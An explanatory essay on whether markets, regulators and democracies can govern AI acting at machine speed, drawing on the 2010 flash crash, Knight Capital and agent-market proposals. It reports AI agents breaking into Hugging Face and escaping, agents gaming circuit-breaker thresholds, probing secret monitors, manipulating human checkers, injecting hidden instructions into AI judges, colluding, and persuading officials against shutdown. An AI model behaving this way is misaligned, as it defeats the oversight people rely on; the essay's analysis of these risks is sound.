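Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Share prices had already fallen amid worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling about $4.1 billion worth of futures, 75,000 contracts tracking the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

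The program therefore sold faster when the market was busy, but a busy market does not always have many buyers. High-frequency trading firms, which trade by computer and rarely hold anything for long, bought some of the first contracts and then began trading them back and forth with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. This extra volume raised the program's sales target. If volume tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, for example, the program would try to sell 5,400 a minute instead of 1,800, even if no new investor had appeared. The fund finished selling in 20 minutes, although it had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand.

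The contract lost over 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in it for five seconds, under a rule meant to prevent cascading price falls. Some sellers held back, buyers returned, and the price rose by almost 4 per cent in the three minutes after trading resumed.

Many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and the people who had to decide whether to restart them did not know what was happening. Some feared a disaster they had not yet heard about. Others switched to trading by hand but could keep up with only a few shares. With so many buyers gone, some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to honour, and shares sold for as little as a cent.

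By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. After the close, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40 p.m., including purchases of shares for one cent a few hours earlier. According to SEC testimony, officials had agreed on that threshold only as the markets closed. Somebody who had sold shares at 59 per cent below the 2:40 price therefore did not get them back.

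On 10 June, 35 days after the crash, the SEC approved a rule that automatically paused trading for five minutes on every US exchange in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. In September it approved clearer rules for cancelling trades. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, the regulators published their full findings on 30 September, almost five months after the exchange had stopped the fall.

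The pause worked partly because the companies were worth about as much at 2:45 as they had been at 2:30. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if major news broke. A pause can also encourage the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent move. Investors rushed to sell while they could, the market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator dropped the rule.

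### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) found that the firm had installed new code incorrectly, which set off an old, defective function. The function could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The system sent over four million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

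Before trading began, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails about the error to a group of staff, but nobody acted on them. If the losses built up evenly, each minute of delay cost about $10 million.

The SEC had already adopted a suitable rule, its market access rule, in 2010. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the rule requires firms to guard against erroneous and duplicate orders, and against orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Knight had some automated controls on its overall exposure, but it had not linked them to the account where the unwanted trades were piling up. In 2013, the CFTC argued in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* that safeguards relying on human judgment and speeds needed rethinking.

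The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few of the roughly 150 affected shares, so Knight bore nearly all of the loss. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued it with $400 million in exchange for about 73 per cent of the company. The SEC fined Knight more than 14 months after the incident, and the fine was under 3 per cent of what the firm had lost. The risk of such a loss therefore gave the firm a much stronger reason to check its software than the risk of a fine did.

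### What each method needs

Exchanges and regulators have used or considered five ways to govern trading at machine speed, and each depends on conditions that may not hold for AI agents.

| Method | What it needs | How it could fail with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | A gate that every action passes through, and a harm that somebody can measure | The agent finds a route around the gate |
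| Automatic pauses | A venue to halt, and a process that can stop safely | Copies keep running elsewhere |
| Reversal afterwards | Good records and reversible harm | The agent has stolen secrets or injured somebody |
| Slowed matching | One venue, or the same rule at every venue | Users move to a faster venue |
| Liability | An identifiable party with enough money, and a court that can reach it | Nobody can find the owner, or the harm exceeds the owner's wealth |

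Slowed matching is the least obvious of these. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When the S&P 500 futures price moves in Chicago, a fund that tracks the same index is briefly mispriced in New York, and the trader whose order arrives first takes the profit. Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that competition had raised the speed a trader needed to profit from these opportunities without making them smaller or rarer.

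Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured such races in London using records of both successful and failed orders, which let them see who lost. A typical FTSE 100 share had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

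One remedy is a speed bump. The American exchange IEX sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second and gives the exchange time to update its own prices first. Budish, Cramton and Shim prefer frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them at a single price, so that traders compete on price. In a 2013 letter to the CFTC, they added that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting in the market.

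Suppose one trader reacts to news δ seconds sooner than another and the exchange holds an auction every τ seconds. If news arrives at a random moment and δ is smaller than τ, the faster trader makes the next auction alone with probability

δ/τ

If a market holds an auction every tenth of a second, a trader with a lead of ten millionths of a second benefits only when news arrives within that last sliver of time before an auction, which happens once in 10,000 times. Aquilina and his co-authors estimated that market designs which ended races to trade first would cut by 17 per cent the trading costs that come from a lack of ready buyers and sellers.

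Holding an auction every tenth of a second would not help a person who needs ten minutes to read the news. With one auction a day, a ten-minute delay would matter less than 1 per cent of the time, but prices would be up to a day out of date. Batching can stop a fast trader from arriving first, but an AI running 1,000 times faster than a person could still do 2.7 years' worth of thinking between daily auctions and use it to make a better plan.

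### Agents that act across many systems

An exchange is an unusually easy place to govern. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records from 6 May 2010, classifies 16 of the 15,422 traders in one futures contract as high-frequency traders. All the traders' orders went through one exchange, and officials could undo a bad trade by correcting two accounts.

An AI agent may use email, rented computers, payment services and other agents to complete a single task, and no single organisation runs all of these. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could have shut down its own platform, but this would not have stopped the agents from running elsewhere. Courts also cannot make data secret again once it has been copied. Stopping an agent can sometimes be dangerous too. If AI agents balanced supply and demand on an electricity grid, a five-second pause might cause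 a blackout.

Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It would be reluctant to spend $50 million on safeguards that removed the risk entirely, even though they would prevent twenty times that amount in expected damage. Regulators could require insurance, but an insurer would have to be willing to cover a loss that size.

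*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators did not write existing laws for the small decisions of billions of AI agents. Some actions that are harmless when people do them become harmful when agents do them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, if ten thousand agents phoned a restaurant every minute to ask about a table, the restaurant would be unable to take any bookings, even if each call were legal.

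### Proposals for agent markets

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes creating the conditions that make exchanges governable for AI agents too. Agents would deal with one another inside a controlled market, with every connection to the outside world monitored and restricted. Each agent, and any agent it helped to create, would need an unforgeable identity tied to a legally verified owner.

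An agent would also have to deposit money before taking on high-stakes work, and would forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. The deposit has to be large when detection is unreliable. If an agent could gain $1 million by cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the deposit must exceed $5 million to make cheating unprofitable.

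Tomašev and his co-authors also suggest tiny taxes on messages between agents. At a tenth of a cent each, a person who sent 100 messages a day would pay ten cents, and an agent that sent ten million would pay $10,000. Circuit breakers would respond in stages to warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions. They might first slow a single agent, and in an emergency they would pause everything non-essential until somebody had examined the problem.

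Agents could learn to avoid these rules. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, warns that they might trade just below the level that triggers a halt, or profit from predictable market behavior after one. Tomašev and his colleagues would keep the details of monitoring secret from the agents. This may help for a while, but an agent that can run thousands of small experiments might still find the limits. Secrecy also conflicts with the principle that people should be able to know the rules they or their agents must follow.

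A completely isolated market would be safe but nearly useless, because agents are valuable for what they do outside it. The DeepMind researchers want human approval for consequential actions, but they accept that agents could make too many requests for people to check, or could manipulate the people checking them. They therefore think automated overseers may need the power to stop agents at superhuman speed. Careful agents might also lose business to faster, careless ones, but the researchers hope customers would pay more for agents with a safety certificate.

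Agents are spreading without such a market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) says the world is heading for an agent economy that arises spontaneously, with few barriers between it and the human economy. Requiring agents to have identities and deposits would be much easier before companies depend on agents that have neither.

Other researchers are working on the rules of exchange. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) argues for making those rules explicit and open to formal analysis before studying how agents behave under them. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market in which researchers can add features such as refunds and see how agents respond. In *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues simulated a market with Claude agents and designed its main functions together instead of tuning them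 separately. Their measure of how well the whole market worked rose by 79 per cent. The gain came through a trading rule that helped only when slow traders were present, which is modest evidence that designers can make room for slower participants.

Central banks are considering similar tools. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that having a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank is considering safeguards that could halt trading across a whole market. Breeden also warned that AI capabilities can spread across borders through shared technology, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. A halt in London might therefore only shift the problem elsewhere.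 In November 2026 her colleague Jonathan Hall warned that agents could also collude, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

### Markets and democracy without a forecast

Every circuit breaker requires someone to foresee roughly what will go wrong. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, August 2026) argues that markets and democracy can cope with great changes that nobody foresees. No nineteenth-century official could have planned for a coal miner's descendants to work as ultrasound technicians. Employers offered new jobs when the work became worth doing, and voters supported welfare states when growth left people behind.

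Markets work without a forecast because prices reveal knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. Goldstein and Salib doubt that even a superintelligent planner could replace markets, since some of the information does not exist until a customer has to choose. They also think an early advantage need not last. Rockefeller and Carnegie dominated oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

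Goldstein and Salib's case for democracy relies partly on error correction. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. Losers accept the result because they expect another chance. Goldstein and Salib think error correction becomes more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict, and as long-lived rulers or new technology make it easier to entrench a mistake.

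In the theory of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces their labour. Goldstein and Salib reply by imagining that one private company owns all AI labour. They write that a democracy could easily expropriate the company and share out the proceeds, or regulate it heavily, and they count this as a reason to expect governments to keep serving voters. If they are right, some shareholders should worry, because human institutions could govern advanced AI successfully by not honouring the company's shares.

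*Liberalism Forever* does not consider whether decisions could be made too fast for democracy to correct them. It comes closest when it discusses a superintelligence that does millions of years of moral reflection in an hour. Goldstein and Salib would let the AI publish its conclusions and argue for them, but not impose them. People could then take as long as they liked to decide, so this approach works only for decisions that can wait.

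They also point out that AI systems can multiply quickly, so if each had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide the election. They suggest denying votes to AI systems that merely serve a human, limiting the AI share of the vote, or restricting AI reproduction, and protecting some of these rules in the constitution. They worry less about markets, which they think cope well when people can do more. They note that one trader with software can already direct millions of transactions a day. The crash of 2010 only partly supports this view, because the market recovered with the help of an automatic pause and many cancelled trades.

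### Elections on a human clock

If a government introduces a bad policy at a random point in a four-year term, voters wait two years on average before they can remove the government. If the world changes ten times faster than usual, they wait through 20 years' worth of change, and at 1,000 times the usual pace, 2,000 years' worth. More frequent elections would not help much because voters need time to see what a policy does.

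Voters had far more chances to correct mistakes during industrialisation than they would if AI brought similar change ten times faster. Britain held about 40 general elections in the nearly 170 years between 1760, around the start of the Industrial Revolution, and 1928, when women gained the vote on the same terms as men. For most of that time, the majority of adults could not vote. If the same amount of change took 17 years, there would be three or four elections. That might be enough to replace a bad government, but probably not to invent factory inspection, public health, state pensions and universal suffrage in turn.

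Societies can also correct mistakes between elections. Courts can stop an unlawful policy within days, journalists can expose one within hours, and customers can leave a bad company without waiting for anyone else to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, officials protected its depositors over a weekend. But these faster checks work under rules that elected governments can change, so they are least reliable when the mistake is in the rules or when the government does not want it corrected.

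Goldstein and Salib say liberal institutions will need updating, perhaps radically. Kolt goes further and calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself. Industrialisation is good evidence that markets and democracy can find solutions nobody predicted, but we can learn little from it about how fast they could do so.

### Using AI inside institutions

Governments could use AI to work faster. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to have AI help write and revise its laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. How much time AI would save elsewhere depends on which steps are slow. For the EU's AI Act, final drafting, votes and publication took about eight of the 63 months between proposal and enforcement, so the process would still have taken about 55 months if AI had done all of that instantly. To save much more time, the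 EU would have had to shorten negotiations or give companies less time to prepare.

AI negotiators might help, but they need accurate estimates of what people want. Chen and colleagues describe Project Swap, in which agents traded books for 201 people. The outcome scored 0.55 on the participants' own rankings, and 0.89 was possible. About 85 per cent of the shortfall arose because the agents' estimates of what their owners liked were imprecise. Perfect trading based on the same estimates would have raised the score only to about 0.60. Agents acting for a government would have to work from its aims, which are harder to state than a taste in books.

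AI could also monitor compliance. Goldstein and Salib expect it to make detecting fraud and checking contracts cheaper, but how well it works depends heavily on what the operator rewards the monitor for. In Chen and colleagues' simulated market, paying an AI monitor for each report led it to repeat itself, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. Adding monitors may not help if they all run on the same model. Chen and colleagues recommend treating copies that agree as a single source.

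AI judges could decide simple disputes in seconds. The DeepMind researchers propose using them to determine whether an agent did the work it was paid for, and say independent bodies should supply the judges and protect them from manipulation. A party could, for example, hide instructions to the judge in its evidence. If the losing side could appeal to a human court, the final decision would still take months, but without appeals, a flaw in the judge might affect millions of cases before anybody noticed.

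### AI that obeys the law

Another approach is to build AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines this proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues. They base it on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An employee who commits fraud for an employer is still responsible for it, which makes it harder for employers to profit by having others do their illegal work.

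Law-following AI would largely solve the problem of applying a rule quickly. An agent that checked its own actions would enforce the law as fast as it acted, and would continue to do so when it moved from one computer system to another. This is an advantage over a circuit breaker, which works only at one venue.

But someone still has to make a law before an agent can obey it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* adds that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, which do not clearly apply to AI. An agent might also follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. And training could fail, so regulators would need a way to check that an agent that appears to obey the law would still do so when nobody is watching.

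Law-following AI would protect shareholders only as far as the law does. It would refuse to help an executive steal the company, but if a legislature lawfully cancelled the shares, it would record the cancellation in the share register.

### How much people would still decide

Suppose a government needs to make 1,000 decisions a day, and its officials can properly consider that many. If events speed up a hundredfold and the number of decisions rises in proportion, officials can make only 1 per cent of them. If events speed up a thousandfold, they can make 0.1 per cent. The government can delegate the rest to AI to keep up, or it can leave people in charge of every decision and fall behind.

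Ministers personally make a tiny fraction of their governments' decisions and leave the rest to civil servants. People could similarly set goals for AI systems and review random samples of their work. The sample can stay small even when a system makes a very large number of decisions. If 1 per cent of decisions are bad, a reviewer who checks 300 decisions at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad one, whether the AI made 100,000 decisions or 100 million.

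Sampling is much worse at finding rare disasters. If one decision in a million is catastrophic, the same 300 checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it, and the harm may already be done by then. Reviewers also have to recognise a bad decision when they check it. If they recognise only one in ten, they must check about 3,000 decisions to have the same 95 per cent chance.

People may not notice when an AI has served them badly. In Project Deal, another experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, Anthropic's Haiku model sold a bike for $38, while its more capable Opus model sold the same bike for $65. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale. Adding a person does not reliably improve decisions either. In a review of 106 experiments that Chen and colleagues cite, people working with AI did worse on average than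 the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Ministers can also supervise civil servants more easily than they could supervise fast AI, because civil servants work at the same pace as ministers and can explain themselves in a meeting. An AI running 1,000 times faster than its minister would do more than a month's worth of thinking during an hour-long meeting.

A government could reduce the risk by delegating only the decisions it can easily undo. An automated overseer might freeze an account or stop an agent immediately, but the order would lapse after three days unless a person confirmed it. Permanent measures, such as cancelling shares or changing the overseer's own powers, would always require human approval. This would protect owners from instant confiscation, though a series of false alarms could still lock them out of their property for weeks. People would also keep control of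 the decisions that are hardest to reverse, as long as those decisions can wait and nobody uses thousands of small, reversible ones to bring about the same result first.

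## Whether governments and physical limits can hold fast AI systems back

However fast an AI system thinks, it needs chips, electricity, a building with a permit, and a developer with enough money and legal permission to run it. Existing companies and governments control all of these, so speed alone does not give the system power over anything. If an electricity company disconnects a data centre, an AI running there that thinks a thousand times faster than a person stops just as a slower one would.

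Officials can withhold what an AI needs without acting as fast as it does. For example, a regulator can deny a data centre the constant power it needs with a single decision to refuse a grid connection. Very fast AI may also be harder to hide than ordinary AI, because running a large model on today's fastest chips takes more than a thousand of them.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that powerful people mostly owe their position to authority and trust, which get many others to cooperate with them. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

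A reader replied that thousands of nearly identical AI copies could cooperate far more easily than people do, and could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for an audience. Patel's own example supports this, because Britain's inventors were powerful as a group. But even perfectly united copies need computers to run on.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Researchers invent a method, then companies turn it into products, and then people have to decide to use them and reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to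 consist of supervising AI.

A September 2025 guide to the essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in the newsletter of the same name, argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious, and a more intelligent adviser would not necessarily get it replaced. The guide adds that in law, AI may simply help both sides fight harder.

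Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near this. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk from July, Narayanan told AI researchers to take the possibility seriously, but he still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

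Their argument about misuse is different, because criminals can use AI without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, points out that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. The main techniques are well known, and rivals can match the best models within months. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences, to government control over which models companies may release. This weakens the case for relying on physical limits, because a government that controls chips and electricity can restrict how many copies of a model run but may still be unable to restrict who has the model.

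Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compare AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All four reduce a complicated society to summaries people can act on. A price summarises what buyers want and what production costs, and a language model summarises a vast amount of writing. Farrell and Shalizi reject the idea that such models are becoming agents. In their view, the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and AI is a further stage of it.

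They don't forecast how fast people will adopt AI, and they think the consequences are impossible to predict. Their comparison also doesn't imply that people will stay in charge. They write that markets and bureaucracies devoured older and more intimate ways of living and are often indifferent to what happens to individuals, although neither has intentions of its own.

### How quickly people were adopting AI by late 2026

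The economic figures mostly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast so far. American output per hour worked was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, but Axios reported that this figure was revised upward partly because of investment in building AI, which raises output before anyone becomes more productive by using it.

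Lee Vinsel (2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*) told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable. That was an opinion, but earlier figures also suggest that far more people have access to AI tools than use them. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

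AI companies themselves look much less normal. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent six months earlier. The estimate depends on ratings by the company's own models, but it concerns the development that Narayanan and Kapoor say would most threaten their thesis.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, which is also awkward for them. They argue that policy should concentrate on deployment because the benefits and risks of AI arrive when it is deployed, not when it is developed.

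Slow adoption would hold back the economic changes that Trammell and Patel describe. It is a much weaker answer to Bjartur's argument, because a small group that used AI to seize power would not need farmers or hospitals to adopt it.

### What governments and voters stopped in 2026

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In June 2024 Anthropic and the US Defense Department agreed on a contract that let the military use Claude in classified work. The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and kill people without human involvement. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the Pentagon expanded the contract in July 2025 with essentially the same restrictions. That autumn a new official decided the restrictions were too burdensome. When Anthropic refused to give them up, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk,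 a label it usually reserves for companies such as China's Huawei. The designation restricts military contractors' use of Claude, though Ball said at the time that nobody knew exactly how far it reached.

Courts disagreed over whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel Pentagon designation, made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

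The designation punished Anthropic but did not stop it from listing on the stock market that same month. The government used its power over the company to demand fewer limits on what AI may do, so the designation wasn't an attempt to restrain AI.

#### A model withdrawn at short notice

The American government could also act very quickly. In July 2026, Mowshowitz, in *AI #175*, welcomed the return of Anthropic's Claude Fable after a few weeks' absence. He said the episode had set a precedent for applying export controls to models and for ordering a company to take one down with 90 minutes' notice, in this case because of a misunderstanding. The government had not yet given its verdict on OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

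Ninety minutes is far quicker than any of the official responses to the Hugging Face break-in. The order worked because Anthropic ran the model and was willing to obey. It would not have worked on a copy that had escaped to somebody else's computers.

#### The EU's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, 3 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $2 billion. Anthropic raised much more than that in a single day on the stock market, so it would probably worry more about losing European customers than about a fine.

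By early December the Commission had done no more than question OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. A ban on selling a model in Europe would not prevent its developer from training or testing it in California, where the escapes happened.

#### Votes against data centres

American voters tried to restrict the data centres that AI runs on. On 3 November 2026 they decided 41 local measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that they sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

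These votes can block or delay particular sites, but they do not switch off chips that are already running. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and a developer rejected by one can try another. American companies are also building data centres in the Gulf states, which have plenty of energy.

Opponents of data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). A company could answer these complaints by building its own clean power plant and paying part of its neighbours' bills. That would satisfy many opponents without making the AI in the data centre any slower or safer.

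The most drastic pauses of 2026 may have been voluntary. Parekh wrote in *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (late September 2026) that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, while governments were mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

### Why those in control might stop restraining AI

A government that has the power to switch off AI may not want to use it if the country has come to depend on AI. Suppose a country produces $30 trillion a year. If AI does 2 per cent of the work, switching it off for a week costs about $12 billion in lost output. If AI does 90 per cent, it costs about $520 billion, not counting the harm to patients and passengers who relied on it. A minister would be far more reluctant to switch AI off in the second case, even though the law and the switch are the same.

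AI might also persuade officials not to restrict it or shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI may not need to do that. It could offer a minister good economic advice or a lead over a foreign rival, and the minister might correctly conclude that the system was worth keeping on. A general could also decide that removing its restrictions was worthwhile, as the Pentagon did with a system that was far from superintelligent.

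*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, explains how many such decisions could together cause people to lose influence permanently, even if no AI plots against them. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as shopping or voting, and partly because these systems cannot work without them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which gives it a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content even if it does not care about them.

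Kulveit and his co-authors argue that AI weakens both kinds of influence as it replaces people. A company automates because its competitors do. The government then collects less tax from wages and more from AI companies, so it gives more weight to what those companies want. Once AI also does the work of clerks and soldiers, officials lose little by ignoring everyone else. AI also produces more of the news and entertainment that shape what voters believe. A country that refused to automate would fall behind its rivals, so each step may look sensible to the people who take it.

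Oil-rich states give a partial preview of what could happen if AI made governments less dependent on their citizens. Rulers who can fund the state with oil need less from their citizens, and many have given them little say in government. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a windfall, at least in a country that still needs people to work as teachers, police and soldiers.

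### Carvalho's account of concentrated power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a more abrupt version as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome. Even if people control AI, he asks, who will control those people?

In his account, governments badly need growth and fear falling behind other countries, so they exempt AI companies from many ordinary rules. The exemptions give these companies an advantage in buying other businesses, and they gradually absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. Governments then bring them into the security services as partners. A company that supplies most of a country's thinking could threaten to withdraw it and so halt work across the economy, as a general strike does.

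This part of the story requires the leading companies to have a lasting technical advantage. In December 2026 they did not seem to have one. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. But a three-month lead might not remain small, because at 1,000 times human speed each copy of the leading model would do 250 years' worth of thinking before a rival caught up.

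Carvalho then argues that democratic institutions would lose the conditions that sustain them. Rich countries built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions, and their elites needed educated workers and willing soldiers. An elite served by AI and robots would need neither. It would have no material reason to pay for public schools or a basic income, and might retreat into "isolated palace households". Unlike the first part of the argument, this part does not depend on a few companies staying ahead.

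He also expects people to become less capable. If AI outcompetes beginners, fewer people will spend years learning a skill, and the next generation will have fewer experts to learn from. People would then depend on AI sooner than they would from AI's progress alone.

Carvalho thinks there might be no boom and that output could fall dramatically. This is hard to reconcile with full automation, since robots could keep producing whatever their owners wanted. But on his account, small shareholders would do badly with or without a boom, because they would depend on the same weakened courts and legislatures as everybody else.

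### Whether the power to disrupt could replace the power to work

Trammell and Patel discuss a well-known argument that democracy spread because industry needed large numbers of workers, who could easily organise. On this view, if AI makes workers unnecessary, their political power should disappear too. Trammell and Patel reply that real power may also come from "being sufficient for destruction", which many people could still have after they stop being useful to the economy.

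Their example is a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless somebody pays him $100,000 a year. This is illegal today, but they call that a political question rather than a technological one. They want people to have enough power to demand a say in laws and in who gets what, but not enough to destroy the world. They compare this power to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When work became less physical, people could get fit at the gym instead.

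Kulveit objects, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that humans' share of useful violence would shrink to nothing along with their share of capital. Threats would then stop working, and humans would lose control of the state. Carvalho's essay gives the example of Japan's samurai, who were superb swordsmen but no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Similarly, an AI-run police force could discover a plot early, and AI-run laboratories might make a vaccine before the virus spread.

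Trammell and Patel's answer is more convincing for the early years, while AI depends on a limited number of large data centres with vulnerable power lines and cooling. Striking electricians could shut down a data centre without hurting anybody. Later, robots could repair the lines, guard them and build spare capacity elsewhere.

Widely shared destructive power would also be dangerous in itself. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, through malice or by accident, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be 63 per cent. The "kill switch" that Trammell and Ho would give citizens is a safer form of the same idea, though a fast AI might find a way round it.

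### How long physical limits would last

Today a company that wants a new data centre must find engineers, electricians and builders, and order parts from factories that may take years to expand. If robots could build more robots and more factories, shortages of workers and parts would become easier to overcome. Researchers call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describe three stages of an industrial explosion. First, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. Then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if AI did all the thinking, the robots and factories of the second stage could reproduce themselves about once a year with today's physical technology.

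The table compares that with other doubling times. The last column starts from a million robots, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Time to double | Growth in a four-year term | Growth while the EU made its AI Act enforceable | Time to reach a billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years, like the present world economy | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 150 years |
| 3 years | 2.5-fold | 3.4-fold | 30 years |
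| 1 year | 16-fold | 38-fold | 10 years |
| 6 months | 256-fold | About 1,450-fold | 5 years |

If the number of robots doubled every year, physical limits would still keep robots scarce for several years, however fast the AI was. Governments could use that time to register robot factories, inspect them and refuse them electricity. Shortages of raw materials would probably not stop the growth quickly. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at only about 5 per cent and expect it to stay low for a long time, though land and energy would eventually become the main limits.

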